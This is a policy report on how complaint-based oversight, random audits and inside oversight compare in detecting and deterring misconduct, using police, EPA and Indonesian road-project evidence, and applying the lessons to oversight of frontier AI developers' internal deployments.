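# Audits, Inside Oversight and Complaints: How to Monitor Powerful Organisations, Including Frontier AI Developers

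## Complaints, audits and inside oversight defined

Oversight means checking how an organisation uses its power and holding it to account for the findings. Governments appoint overseers for police forces, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants, and have begun to do so for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Overseers differ mainly in how they learn of wrongdoing. Some wait for someone to report it, some choose for themselves what to examine, and some work inside the organisation and watch decisions being made.

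In 2013, after a lengthy trial, a federal judge found that officers of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) were making unconstitutional stops and frisks, and the court appointed an independent monitor to see reforms through. The case concerned Terry stops: brief detentions for which an officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime, but not the stronger evidence that an arrest requires. Supervisors, commanders, the department's own auditors and the monitor's team all review such stops, so New York offers a rare comparison of what differently placed overseers see. The present monitor, the lawyer Mylan Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, gave the court these figures for the first half of 2025:

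| Reviewer | Stops judged lawful | Frisks judged lawful | Searches judged lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who approve the stops | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Executives of each command | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| NYPD Quality Assurance Section | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Court's monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% |

The monitor's team judged 11% of the stops unlawful, while the sergeants and lieutenants who had reviewed the same stops judged 1% unlawful. The NYPD Monitor (2026) found in *Monitor's 32nd Report* that supervisors were still approving nearly all stops, including unlawful ones, at the end of 2025.

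A body that waits for complaints would have learned far less about how common the problem was. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board is such a body. A City of New York review of the board's street-stop cases counted 1,346 closed between January 1997 and March 1999, a period in which the police recorded more than 250,000 stops. That is about one case for every 185 stops. The figures are old, and the comparison is loose because some complaints concerned incidents from earlier years, but the reviewers warned that complaint data could not describe the department's stops in general. People who complain are not a representative sample of the people officers stop. Even when the board establishes that an officer wronged a particular person, it cannot tell whether the other 184 stops were lawful. *Report to the Court on Police Misconduct and Discipline* (Yates, 2024), a study the court requested,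 described the board's share of all examinations of police conduct as "a small minority".

Inside oversight can show why an organisation's numbers change. In 2025 Denerstein's team sat in on fifteen meetings at which police chiefs questioned commanders about unlawful and unrecorded stops. It followed one command, Brooklyn South, from meeting to meeting, and learned things about the command's numbers that neither a complaint nor a sample of stop reports would have explained. One sergeant was removed as supervisor of a special team, partly over unrecorded stops, but kept working with the team and left another stop unrecorded. At the command's third meeting, in March 2025, reviewers found only two encounters with missing paperwork, and commanders had by then disciplined or moved officers who kept failing. In January 2026 the chiefs recalled the command because it had gone back to being lenient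 with officers who repeatedly offended.

### Five choices behind any oversight body

Complaint-based oversight begins when someone reports a wrong. An independent audit is an examination by people outside the organisation who choose what to check and report their own conclusions. The monitor's reviews are independent audits, but the Quality Assurance Section's reviews are not, however careful they are, because its staff work for the police. A general audit examines how a whole organisation or system works instead of one alleged wrong. In a random audit, the auditors choose the targets or the timing by lottery so that the organisation cannot predict them. An audit can be both general and random.

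In operational oversight, or inside oversight, people sit in on, approve, direct or continuously watch an organisation's work. Examples include a police sergeant who signs off a stop and an inspector whom a regulator stations permanently at a nuclear plant. Another is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems.

Bodies with the same label can still differ a great deal, because whoever sets one up has to decide what triggers its work, where its staff are placed, how it chooses what to examine, what it can compel, and who it reports to.

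An overseer may depend on more steps by other people than the public supposes. NACOLE's *Models of Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, a guide from the American association of police oversight bodies, classes nearly 62% of US civilian oversight agencies as "review-focused". In their basic form, these agencies check the quality of complaint investigations that the police have already carried out, so they have nothing to review until a member of the public complains and the department investigates.

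Where overseers work determines what they can see and how easily the people they watch can get rid of them. *Anatomy of the Gun Trace Task Force Scandal* (2022) is the law firm Steptoe's inquiry into a Baltimore police squad whose members robbed residents and lied in official reports. It describes a short-lived arrangement in which prosecutors worked alongside squads and reviewed the legal basis of their investigations as they went on. Two officers who later proved to be corrupt objected. A senior commander sided with them and ended the arrangement, and the department soon transferred the lieutenant who had supported it.

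Auditors can find problems only in the records they select. The NYPD's auditors sample stop reports from every command, according to the NYPD Monitor's *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2025). But from 2023 until March 2026 they left out stops by the Community Response Teams, units whose officers mostly stop people on their own initiative. Denerstein, the monitor, told ProPublica that unlawful stops by these teams "went undetected". In a letter to the court, Denerstein (2026) conceded that her published compliance rates for self-initiated stops were probably too high.

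An audit of stop reports cannot find stops that officers never wrote up, so the NYPD Monitor's team also watches body-camera video. Officers had filed no report for 26% of the stops in the team's 2025 sample. This figure did not represent the city as a whole, because the team had drawn a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, regardless of how common that category was. On October 6, 2026, the monitor published a corrected report that weighted each category by its actual frequency. The rate fell to 18%, or more than 5,500 unreported stops in the year.

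An overseer's powers of compulsion can cover both obtaining evidence and imposing consequences. Steptoe's investigators conducted more than 160 interviews but had no power to subpoena anyone, and no member of the task force agreed to talk to them. In New York, the complaint board can recommend discipline, but the police commissioner makes the final decision. ABC News' *The NYPD often shows leniency to officers* quotes Yates as saying that commissioners have shown "an inordinate willingness to excuse illegal stops". Letting an overseer decide instead would reduce the force's operational independence, which is its freedom to make its own day-to-day decisions.

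The last choice is who receives the findings. The Quality Assurance Section sends its findings to the command it audited, and some precincts have rejected them. The monitor publicly files her findings with a federal judge.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) give the best-known defence of oversight by complaint in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting to supervise federal agencies, and McCubbins and Schwartz answered that there are two ways to supervise. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks on agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. A "fire alarm" is a set of rules that lets citizens and interest groups do the watching, by giving them access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help in organising themselves.

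Magazinnik sets out the reasoning in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture course. Legislators want re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes their time and money, and much of what it examines won't matter to voters. With alarms, constituents spend their own time and money watching, they raise only the problems they care about, and the legislator who responds can claim the credit. Since this oversight takes almost no time or money from Congress, Congress will not neglect it, and agencies will be highly accountable. An agency that expects someone to raise the alarm may also behave better beforehand.

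This is a persuasive account of what legislators prefer, but it doesn't show that alarms uncover more wrongdoing. A legislator seeking credit loses nothing when a harm goes unreported, so a system can suit Congress well and still miss most of what agencies do wrong. The theory also explains little about what happens after an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that the theory assumes aggrieved interests "invariably" sound one, while scholars knew far less about when individual legislators then step in.

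That "invariably" holds only if the people harmed know that it happened and who did it, can speak without bringing something worse on themselves, and are believed. An industry association fighting a new regulation meets these conditions easily. The Baltimore officers chose victims who did not, often people involved in drug dealing. Steptoe's investigators found that most victims never complained, and that when one did and the officers denied the allegations, the department almost never believed the victim. No colleague reported the officers either. The case broke through what the investigators called "happenstance and luck", when detectives from two county forces working on a drugs case found an illegally placed tracking device on a suspect's car and traced it to a member of the squad.

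The same weakness exists in a milder form in New York. The court's community liaison, whose staff gather residents' accounts of police encounters, repeatedly finds confusion about what counts as a "police stop". A person who is unsure whether an encounter was a stop cannot judge whether the officer had legal grounds for it.

Magazinnik also presents an objection by the political scientist Rachel Potter, who finds the theory too static because agencies respond to the procedures legislators set up, and often move first. The Baltimore officers' choice of victims was a crude response of this kind. Patrols are open to the same objection when the people under scrutiny can guess the route, which is the main argument for choosing targets at random.

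Alarms have an advantage beyond their convenience for legislators, because sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If officers commit some grave abuse once in every 10,000 stops, an auditor who checks 300 stops at random has about a 3% chance of seeing a case. The same sample would almost certainly reveal a practice that affects one stop in ten. For the rare abuse, a victim who comes forward is more useful than any affordable audit.

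### How to judge an overseer

Four results of oversight matter. Detection is the share of wrongs that the overseer learns about. Deterrence is the wrongdoing that people avoid because they expect consequences. Correction is whatever follows a finding, such as discipline, redress for the victim or a changed rule. Public trust is outsiders' willingness to accept the overseer's word, and it is worth having only where the overseer deserves it. Steptoe's investigators named much the same results when they concluded that Baltimore's system "to deter, detect, and punish misconduct" had neither credibility nor legitimacy inside or outside the force.

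Detecting misconduct does not ensure that anyone is disciplined for it. By the first half of 2025, the NYPD had become fairly good at detecting unlawful stops, but officers who made them still faced little risk of serious consequences. In those six months, its auditors identified 305 unlawful stops and passed them to the commands responsible. By Denerstein's count, commanders took no action on 97 of them and rejected the auditors' finding in 29 more. They gave the officer instructions in 150 cases, made a negative entry in a feedback system in 21, and imposed formal command discipline in 8.

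The number of wrongs an overseer finds is an unreliable way to rank overseers, because it depends on both how many wrongs people commit and what fraction of them the overseer detects. Suppose officers in an invented force commit 1,000 wrongs a year and the overseer detects 10% of them, giving 100 findings. A better overseer detects 40%, and officers respond by halving their wrongdoing. Findings double to 200 even though conduct has improved. If wrongdoing later drops to 200, findings fall to 80, which is fewer than under the weaker overseer, and a critic could accuse the better one of idleness.

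Something like the first step happened in New York. When the Quality Assurance Section began its reviews, its staff judged stops lawful at far higher rates than the monitor did. The monitor's team helped them improve their audits, and their results moved close to hers. Someone who read only the in-house figures could have concluded that policing had got worse, when in fact the audits had improved. Counts also change for reasons unrelated to oversight. In a statement in Amsterdam News (2026), the department says its officers reported more than 680,000 stops in 2011 and fewer than 30,000 in 2025. A drop of that size would reduce the number of unlawful stops even if the unlawful share had risen.

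Complaint totals are even harder to interpret, since a fall can mean that officers behave better or that residents have given up complaining. A rate from a random sample, taken by the same method each year, is more reliable, and so is a comparison of how several reviewers judge the same cases. Baltimore had neither for its plainclothes squads, and Steptoe's investigators knew of no way to determine how much corruption there had been over twenty years, because so few of the corrupt acts were ever discovered.

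### Frontier AI developers and the claim under test

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what they do with these models happens out of public view. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited external oversight.

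When a company releases a model, customers and journalists notice its faults, and the publicity often pushes the company to fix them. Internal use generates no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, and most legal duties apply only when a company releases a system to outsiders. Some newer rules also cover internal use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for periodic private reports, according to Charnock and colleagues, but a developer's report on itself is not an independent audit.

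The conditions for a working fire alarm are therefore poor here. Outsiders put at risk by an internal model may never learn that it exists. Employees are best placed to raise the alarm, but they depend on the company for their living.

This report tests the claim that inside oversight, combined with general and random audits, outperforms complaint-based oversight in detection, deterrence, correction and public trust. The reasoning is that insiders notice problems that an audit sample leaves out, while auditors whom the organisation does not control catch problems that insiders overlook or excuse. Complaint-based oversight here means relying on complaints as the main source of knowledge. A police force or an AI company could still hear complaints under the alternative.

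## Oversight that starts from a complaint

Before a complaint can lead to discipline for a police officer, several people have to act on it. Someone at the police department or an oversight body receives it (intake) and decides which rule the officer would have broken if the account were true (classification). An investigator interviews witnesses and collects records. Someone then weighs the evidence and "sustains" the allegation if it meets the standard of proof, which is usually that misconduct is more likely than not. Others may recommend a penalty, and a police chief or disciplinary board decides whether to impose it. NACOLE's *Oversight Models* describes most of these steps for cities designing a system.

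### Where complaints drop out

Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, followed civilian complaints filed between 2015 and 2020 in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. In Philadelphia they could also read the police department's unpublished investigation memos and see why cases failed. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract and body give different totals for allegations, so the figures may change.

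In Philadelphia, investigators closed many cases when the complainant missed a step. The department also publicly labelled 35% of allegations "departmental violations", which suggests paperwork errors. In the 2017 files, the researchers found that 36% of the allegations under this label concerned constitutional violations such as improper stops, searches and arrests, and another 18% concerned property offences, including theft. Anyone who used the public data to look for a pattern of illegal searches would have missed the ones filed under this label.

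City rules gave investigators 75 days to finish, and later 90. In 2017 they took 181 days on average, and one investigation lasted 1,118 days. They usually rejected an allegation because the officer denied it, because they gave the officer's account more weight, or because they could not corroborate the complainant's. Some of this is unavoidable when the two accounts conflict and there were no other witnesses. The department also sustained no civil rights allegations, a category that includes racial profiling, in the whole period, which is harder to explain. It is under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, in a case alleging racial bias in its stops.

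About three-quarters of sustained allegations led only to training or counselling. Most of the others went to the Police Board of Inquiry, whose members were supposed to apply the same more-likely-than-not test but sometimes demanded stronger proof. In one case, security video showed an officer striking a person in the mouth with a gun during an arrest. Internal investigators sustained the allegation, but the board found the officer not guilty because its members were unsure whether the blow was intentional. In another, investigators and the board agreed that an officer had deliberately driven into an unarmed cyclist. The officer pleaded guilty to a "motor vehicle violation" and received a reprimand.

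The results for the three cities, scaled to 1,000 allegations each, come from the figures of Ba and colleagues:

| Stage reached | New York | Chicago | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 947 | 618 | 963 |
| Sustained | 99 | 116 | 135 |
| Suspension or lost vacation | 7 | 59 | under 5 |
| Officer left the force | 2 | 26 | none recorded |

Chicago's investigators never started, or halted, more than a third of cases, but most of the allegations they sustained led to a penalty for the officer. New York and Philadelphia investigated nearly every case but punished almost no officers. The table is a poor guide to which city is strictest, because the mix of allegations differs between the cities and the figures leave out officers whom a department fired by another route. It does show that a city can investigate a high share of cases and still discipline very few officers.

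### From 1,000 wrongs to one penalty

These figures cover only cases in which someone complained. To see how complaint-based oversight performs against all misconduct, suppose that officers in an imaginary city commit 1,000 wrongs in a year and that victims complain about one in ten. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, because complaint files don't record how many people stayed silent. For simplicity, each complaint contains one allegation, and every allegation is true.

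At New York's rates, investigators would look into about 95 of the 100 complaints and sustain 10. Roughly one would end with an officer losing vacation days, being suspended or being fired. At Chicago's rates, they would investigate 62, sustain about 12 and impose a penalty of that kind in eight or nine. The chance that a wrong leads to such a penalty is the product of four shares: the share of wrongs that people report, the share of reports that investigators pursue, the share of pursued cases that they sustain, and the share of sustained cases that end in such a penalty. For New York this is about 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.105 × 0.09, or just under one in a thousand.

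Even if investigators were perfect and every sustained case brought a penalty, the city would punish only 100 of the 1,000 wrongs, because nobody reported the other 900. Some complaints are also mistaken or false, so even perfect investigators would not sustain them all, and a low rate of sustained complaints does not by itself prove a whitewash.

The shares may also depend on one another. Ba and colleagues argue that when residents see that complaints have no effect, fewer will complain, which leaves the overseer with even less information. This is plausible, but their draft still had blanks in place of the results on willingness to complain.

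### Who stays silent

Under-reporting matters more when some victims are less likely to complain than others, because complaint totals can then mislead an overseer about which district is worst. Suppose officers commit 100 wrongs in a prosperous district, where 20% of victims complain, and 400 in a poor one, where 3% do. The overseer receives 20 complaints from the prosperous district and 12 from the poor one, so it sends its staff to the prosperous one. If every victim were equally likely to complain, the totals would be too low everywhere, but the overseer could still use them to find the worst district.

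NACOLE lists disabled people, people isolated by poverty, sex workers and gang members among those unlikely to complain, even about serious abuse. When one of them does complain, investigators may mistake a common practice for a one-off. Overseers may also never hear of prosecutions that collapse because of police misconduct, unless they have staff who follow cases through the courts.

Other victims don't know they have been wronged. If an officer stops a driver on a false pretext, the driver may believe it, and someone whose records an officer looks up without cause will probably never find out. Some wrongs have no single victim. If an officer claims overtime for hours not worked, all taxpayers share the loss, and none has much reason to file a complaint.

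Philadelphia keeps a separate file of internal complaints, mostly from police employees or their relatives. It gives an idea of what civilians miss. Ba and colleagues sampled 150 of the 1,349 complaints filed between January 2015 and October 2020. About 38% of the allegations were serious charges such as physical abuse, domestic violence, sexual misconduct or other crimes, compared with 17% in civilians' complaints. Among lesser violations, the most common internal allegation was breaking the rules on body-worn cameras. This was not among the five most common allegations from civilians, who can rarely tell whether a camera is on.

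The department sustained 58% of internal allegations and 16% of those from civilians. Colleagues often know which rule an officer broke and where the evidence is, but they may also report only when the proof is already strong. The researchers deliberately took 15 of the 150 files from the most serious categories, which may exaggerate the difference in seriousness. Even so, the comparison supports part of the case for inside oversight, because people inside an organisation can report wrongs that outsiders cannot see. Whether they will report them is a separate problem, which also arises at AI companies.

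### Three kinds of civilian oversight

Almost all large American cities now have some form of civilian oversight of the police. De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner identified 144 local oversight agencies and collected data from 97 of them for *Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2016). Most of the agencies handle complaints in some way, but they become involved at different stages of the process.

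Review-focused agencies, which check completed police investigations, made up 40% of the sample. This is well below NACOLE's national figure of nearly 62%, perhaps because small volunteer boards were less likely to take part in the survey. The Police Assessment Resource Center's *Review of National Police Oversight Models* (2005) described the board in St. Paul, Minnesota, which had one staff member and $37,160 a year to review investigations by a force of 555 officers. Two of its seven members were police officers. The same review found that many boards lacked expertise and often agreed with the police at least 90% of the time. The police may have investigated well in those cases, but a board that sees only the police's file is unlikely to discover when they haven't.

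Investigation-focused agencies, 35% of the sample, employ their own investigators, as New York's complaint board does. They can interview witnesses whom the police ignored, but they cost the most to run. They are still mostly limited to the complaints they receive, and NACOLE warns that investigating individual complaints may not reveal department-wide problems.

The remaining 25% were auditor/monitor agencies, which look for patterns and press for changes in policy, training and supervision. They differ from court-appointed monitors such as New York's, who enforce a judge's orders. NACOLE cautions that few people with the title of auditor conduct audits in the technical sense, and that these agencies almost always depend on complaints for their data. An agency that studies trends in complaints still relies on complaints, though it uses them more systematically, and its statistics omit victims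 who don't complain.

Many agencies mix these roles. Whatever the model, the police nearly always keep the final decision on discipline. Among the 100 largest US police agencies, Ba and colleagues found 69 with civilian oversight. Of the 69 oversight bodies, 46 could investigate independently, 42 could issue subpoenas and 40 could recommend discipline, but only five could impose it.

Auditor/monitor agencies report the most influence. In the survey by De Angelis and colleagues, 72% of them said that the police frequently or very frequently carried out their recommendations, compared with 42% of investigative agencies and 34% of review agencies. These figures are the agencies' own assessments. The agencies also make different kinds of recommendations, and a police chief may find it easier to rewrite a training manual than to suspend an officer.

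### What the studies can and cannot show

*Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (Terrill and Ingram, 2015) is the most detailed comparison of complaint systems. It examines two years of records from each of eight cities, between 2004 and 2008. Investigators sustained 609 of 5,563 allegations (10.9%). For improper force, they sustained 21 of 1,108 (1.9%).

Terrill and Ingram then tested whether the type of system made a difference, using cities where internal affairs units worked alone as the baseline. The odds that an allegation would be sustained were 78% higher where a citizen board reviewed the outcomes of police investigations, which would raise a 10% chance to about 16.5%. The odds were 80% lower in Portland, where an independent office took in complaints and decided which to refer for investigation. They were not significantly different from the baseline in Albuquerque, where an independent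 office investigated serious allegations itself.

The study covered too few cities to show that review works and independent investigation doesn't. The review group contained three cities, and Portland and Albuquerque were each the only example of their type. Anything else distinctive about Portland's police, residents or records would therefore look like an effect of its intake office. The analysis also left out Portland's many undecided cases.

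The study also found that the odds of a sustained finding were 39% lower when officers' own commanders investigated than when internal affairs did, after controlling for the city and for force and discourtesy allegations. Similarly, in New York's stop reviews, the supervisors closest to the officers were the most lenient. Allegations from Black complainants had 43% lower odds of success than those from white complainants. The study could not establish why, but if residents notice such a difference, some will have less reason to complain.

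Hickman's earlier national analysis (2006), cited by Terrill and Ingram, conflicts with this finding on civilian review. It found that police agencies with a civilian complaint board sustained 6% of complaints about force, compared with 11% at agencies without one. Both results could be accurate, because the rate depends on who complains as well as on how well complaints are investigated. If a new board makes complaining easier, so that complaints double from 100 to 200 and sustained complaints rise from 10 to 15, the rate falls from 10% to 7.5% even though the board has sustained more complaints. De Angelis and colleagues conclude that such rates are not a reliable way to compare oversight agencies.

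A better test would measure what officers do. Ali and Pirog tried this in *Social Accountability and Institutional Change* (2019), using a survey of 80 jurisdictions with civilian oversight. California's Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *Accountability Outline*, a draft that the board has not approved, gives their main figures. Every type of oversight was associated with a smaller racial gap in arrests for disorderly conduct, an offence that leaves officers wide discretion. The gap was smaller by about 20.7 arrests per 100,000 adults a year. For killings by police, only investigative agencies were associated with a narrowing racial gap, of about 6% for each additional year the agency had existed.

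These are the most encouraging results for civilian oversight, and they suggest that an oversight body's powers matter more for the most serious conduct. But *Civilian Oversight*, the Council on Criminal Justice's assessment of the research, reports that the design did not control for changes in policing over the same years. A city that strengthens its oversight may also change its training, leadership or arrest policy, any of which could narrow the gap.

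Most of the agencies that De Angelis and colleagues surveyed were created after a scandal, and only 11% began as a preventive measure. This also makes it hard to tell from a simple comparison whether oversight works. The overseers may look ineffective because their cities started with worse policing, or effective because misconduct fell after an unusually bad year, as it might have done whatever the city did.

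There is even less evidence on trust. The Council on Criminal Justice found no research confirming that civilian oversight strengthens trust in the police. When Ba and colleagues showed New Yorkers accurate statistics on how rarely complaints led to discipline, average trust in the police fell from 2.86 to 2.72 on a four-point scale. Everyone in the survey saw some information of this kind, so there was no comparison group that saw none. A modest fall in trust is also a reasonable response to learning that a system is weak, and a city that wanted to avoid it would do better to improve the system than to hide the figures.

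### Why complaints are still worth having

Overseers still need complaints. They take the overseer little effort to gather, as the fire-alarm theory holds, and they come from places and times that no inspector covers. A complainant can also supply what official records omit, such as a stop for which the officer filed no report. The economist Benjamin Olken tested how well local people monitor road projects in Indonesia compared with professional auditors.

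A complaint also concerns a particular person, who may want an apology, an explanation or the return of seized property. An audit that finds 11% of stops unlawful does not help someone whose stop was not in the sample. Some cities offer mediation between complainants and officers. Twenty-nine agencies told De Angelis and colleagues that they ran such programmes, and the team's review of research suggests that mediation benefits both sides, especially when the alleged misconduct is less serious.

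Complaints may be most useful when taken together, as a warning about particular officers. In the records Terrill and Ingram studied, 139 of 2,331 patrol officers (6%) had five or more allegations each and accounted for about 44% of all allegations. If allegations had been distributed independently and at random, only eight or nine officers would have had five or more. That comparison overstates the evidence against these officers, because one encounter can produce several allegations against the same officer and some cities generate more complaints than others. Officers who make many stops and arrests also have more chances to attract complaints.

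*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) found a strong relationship in Chicago between the civilian allegations against an officer and serious misconduct, as measured by civil rights lawsuits. This is a strong argument for keeping and counting complaints even when investigators cannot prove them. A department can retrain or supervise an officer with an alarming record without deciding that each allegation is true. However, complaints and lawsuits both depend on someone coming forward, so an officer who chooses victims unlikely to do so could have a clean record on both measures.

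### Opening a case without a complaint

An overseer that handles complaints does not always have to wait for one. The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland is an independent office that investigates complaints against the police. Under the Police (Northern Ireland) Act 1998, it can also investigate on its own initiative when an officer appears to have committed a crime or a disciplinary offence and an investigation would be in the public interest. The chief constable must also refer to the Ombudsman any case in which police conduct may have caused a death.

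These powers address different weaknesses of relying on complaints. Mandatory referral removes the need for a complainant when someone has died, since the victim cannot complain and the family may not know what happened. Reporting then depends on the chief constable obeying the law instead of on a relative's persistence. The power to start investigations without a complaint lets the Ombudsman act on a news report, a court case or a tip from inside the force, and continue when witnesses are too frightened to put their names to a complaint. It can also let investigators examine a practice that has harmed many people slightly, if the practice may involve a crime or disciplinary offence.

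Some American overseers have similar powers. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's draft lists authority over allegations from sources other than civilian complaints as a feature of an effective agency, and most agencies surveyed can at least sometimes examine police shootings, serious uses of force and deaths in custody. In California, however, De Angelis and colleagues note that police auditors often had legal authority to conduct independent investigations but seldom used it. When an office has a backlog, the people waiting press it to resolve their own complaints, not to look into wrongs that went unreported.

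Even an ombudsman who opens cases without waiting for complaints needs some sign that something has gone wrong, such as a death, a news story or a tip. An officer whose misconduct produces no such sign is as safe from this ombudsman as from one who waits for complaints.

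## Random and general audits

Auditors who choose cases at random don't need a sign that something has gone wrong. They can examine 100 stop reports drawn from a year's files, or a few towns drawn from a national list. A police officer who picks victims unlikely to complain gets no protection from such an audit, provided the stops are on file. How much the auditors find depends first on how many records they check.

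### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a police department keeps N records, of which d are bad, and auditors draw n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad record is:

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad record, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one.

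If auditors check 40 records at random from a set of 400 that includes 8 bad ones, they have about a 57% chance of drawing at least one bad record. The chance that the first bad record is among the 360 left unchecked is 360 in 400. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 359 in 399, and so on to 353 in 393 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives a 0.43 chance of missing all the bad records. Checking 100 records raises the chance of drawing at least one to about 90%.

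The chance of finding a bad record depends far more on how many records auditors check than on what share of the files they check. If a larger department has 40,000 records and the same 2% are bad, a sample of 100 still has about an 87% chance of including one. Auditors can therefore monitor a very large organisation by checking relatively few records, as long as the wrongdoing is fairly common.

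A sample of 100 records gives only a rough estimate of how common the wrongdoing is. Two bad records in the sample suggest a rate of about 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

The formula holds only if auditors recognise every bad record they draw. If they notice only half, the 90% chance falls to about 66%. Reviewers as lenient as New York's police supervisors would do much worse.

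### When the threat of an audit deters

Auditors also hope to prevent wrongs they will never examine. According to *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), the argument that a government can control corruption with the right combination of monitoring and punishment goes back at least to Becker and Stigler in 1974. Someone who considers only the expected payoff of a dishonest act will refrain if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain.

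Suppose an official can steal $1,000 from a project. Auditors examine 5% of projects and prove 40% of the thefts in the projects they examine. The chance of detection is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, so only a penalty worth more than $50,000 would outweigh the gain. If the auditors examined every project, the chance would be 40%, and a penalty above $2,500 would be enough. The penalty includes everything the official would lose, such as money, a job or the neighbours' respect.

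People misjudge such odds, and many are honest for other reasons, but the condition still explains how more auditing can fail. If nobody punishes what auditors find, the penalty is close to zero and won't outweigh the gain even when detection is certain. New York's police commanders, for example, rarely imposed formal discipline for the unlawful stops that auditors reported to them.

The same arithmetic helps to decide whether audits should be unpredictable. Suppose ten mayors can each steal $1,000 a year, and the penalty for theft is $15,000. Auditors visit one mayor a year, check only that year's accounts and always find any theft. If they follow a published rota, each mayor will stay honest in the year they are audited and steal in the other nine. If the auditors instead pick a mayor at random each year, they do the same number of audits, but every mayor faces a one-in-ten chance each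 year of losing $15,000 for stealing. The expected loss of $1,500 exceeds the $1,000 gain, so all ten have reason to stay honest every year.

With a penalty of $8,000, however, the expected loss under the lottery is only $800, so all ten mayors steal. The rota would still keep one of them honest each year. When audits are rare and penalties light, a certain and announced audit can deter more than a random one, though only in the place the auditors visit. A rota also works better if auditors can examine the accounts for all ten years. Surprise audits are most useful when the evidence soon disappears.

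### Air monitors with a published timetable

Air pollution is evidence of this kind, because a monitor that runs on Tuesday cannot measure Monday's air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties meet national limits on airborne particles. Daily monitoring is expensive, so the EPA has let many sites take readings only one day in six, on dates it has published a year ahead.

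Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution around these sites on the other five days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap at sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared once the EPA retired a monitor. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, as they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

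The agency's inspector general, who has a general remit to audit and investigate it, has since found a similar pattern. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), fine-particle pollution was on average 9% higher when sites that run one day in three were offline. It was 4% higher when daily sites were offline, perhaps because some local agencies switch monitors off on days when they expect dirty air. The evaluators did not claim to prove bad faith at any site. But among the sites with worse air when offline, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the EPA had counted the missing pollution.

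The EPA agreed to share the monitoring timetable only with state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to screen sites against other pollution measurements. That should make the dates harder for factories to learn. But the local agencies still know them, and their governments bear some of the cost when a county fails, so the screening may matter more than the secrecy.

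Unannounced audits do not always find more problems than announced ones. Ehlers and colleagues (2017) ran a Danish trial that randomly assigned public hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation surveys, and found no significant difference in how often hospitals fell short of the standards. One possible reason is that such standards cover matters like how a hospital organises its work, which managers may be unable to improve or fake in the weeks before a visit.

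### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

The closest direct comparison of auditors with local monitoring is Olken's experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Each village was about to surface a dirt road, typically with about $8,800 of public money for construction. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

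Olken also used lotteries to test two ways of involving residents. Some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where project managers accounted for their spending. In others, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Residents returned the forms to a sealed box, and a member of the research team summarised them at the meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug core samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent, and called the difference missing expenditure. Missing expenditure was 27.7% in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it.

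The table gives the change in missing expenditure that Olken estimated for each treatment, in percentage points:

| Treatment | Road alone | Road and related works |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −9.1 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Forms sent out through schools | −7.0 | −6.4 |
| Forms sent out through neighbourhood heads | +2.5 | +1.0 |

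Of these estimates, only the 9.1-point fall is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the 8.5-point fall narrowly misses it. After Olken adjusted for differences between the engineering teams, the effect of sending forms through schools was also significant for the road alone.

Audits did better on average, but the last two rows matter as much for designing a complaints system. Neighbourhood heads belonged to the village government, and Olken found signs that they steered the forms towards people who already favoured the project. Those forms came back with more positive comments, even though more money was missing in those villages. Forms handed out by schools were nearly as effective as the audits.

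The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Olken's explanation is that workers who came to the meetings were defending their own pay, whereas the harm from thin gravel is small for each person and spread across everyone. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire-alarm oversight also depends on people defending their own interests.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about complaint-based oversight. Nobody with powers of investigation followed up the comment forms, so they were weaker than complaints to a body like New York's review board. Every village in the programme also already had access to a provincial unit that investigated allegations, so the experiment shows what audits added to an existing complaints system. Even with that unit in place, officials who had not been promised an audit left more than a quarter of the money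 unaccounted for.

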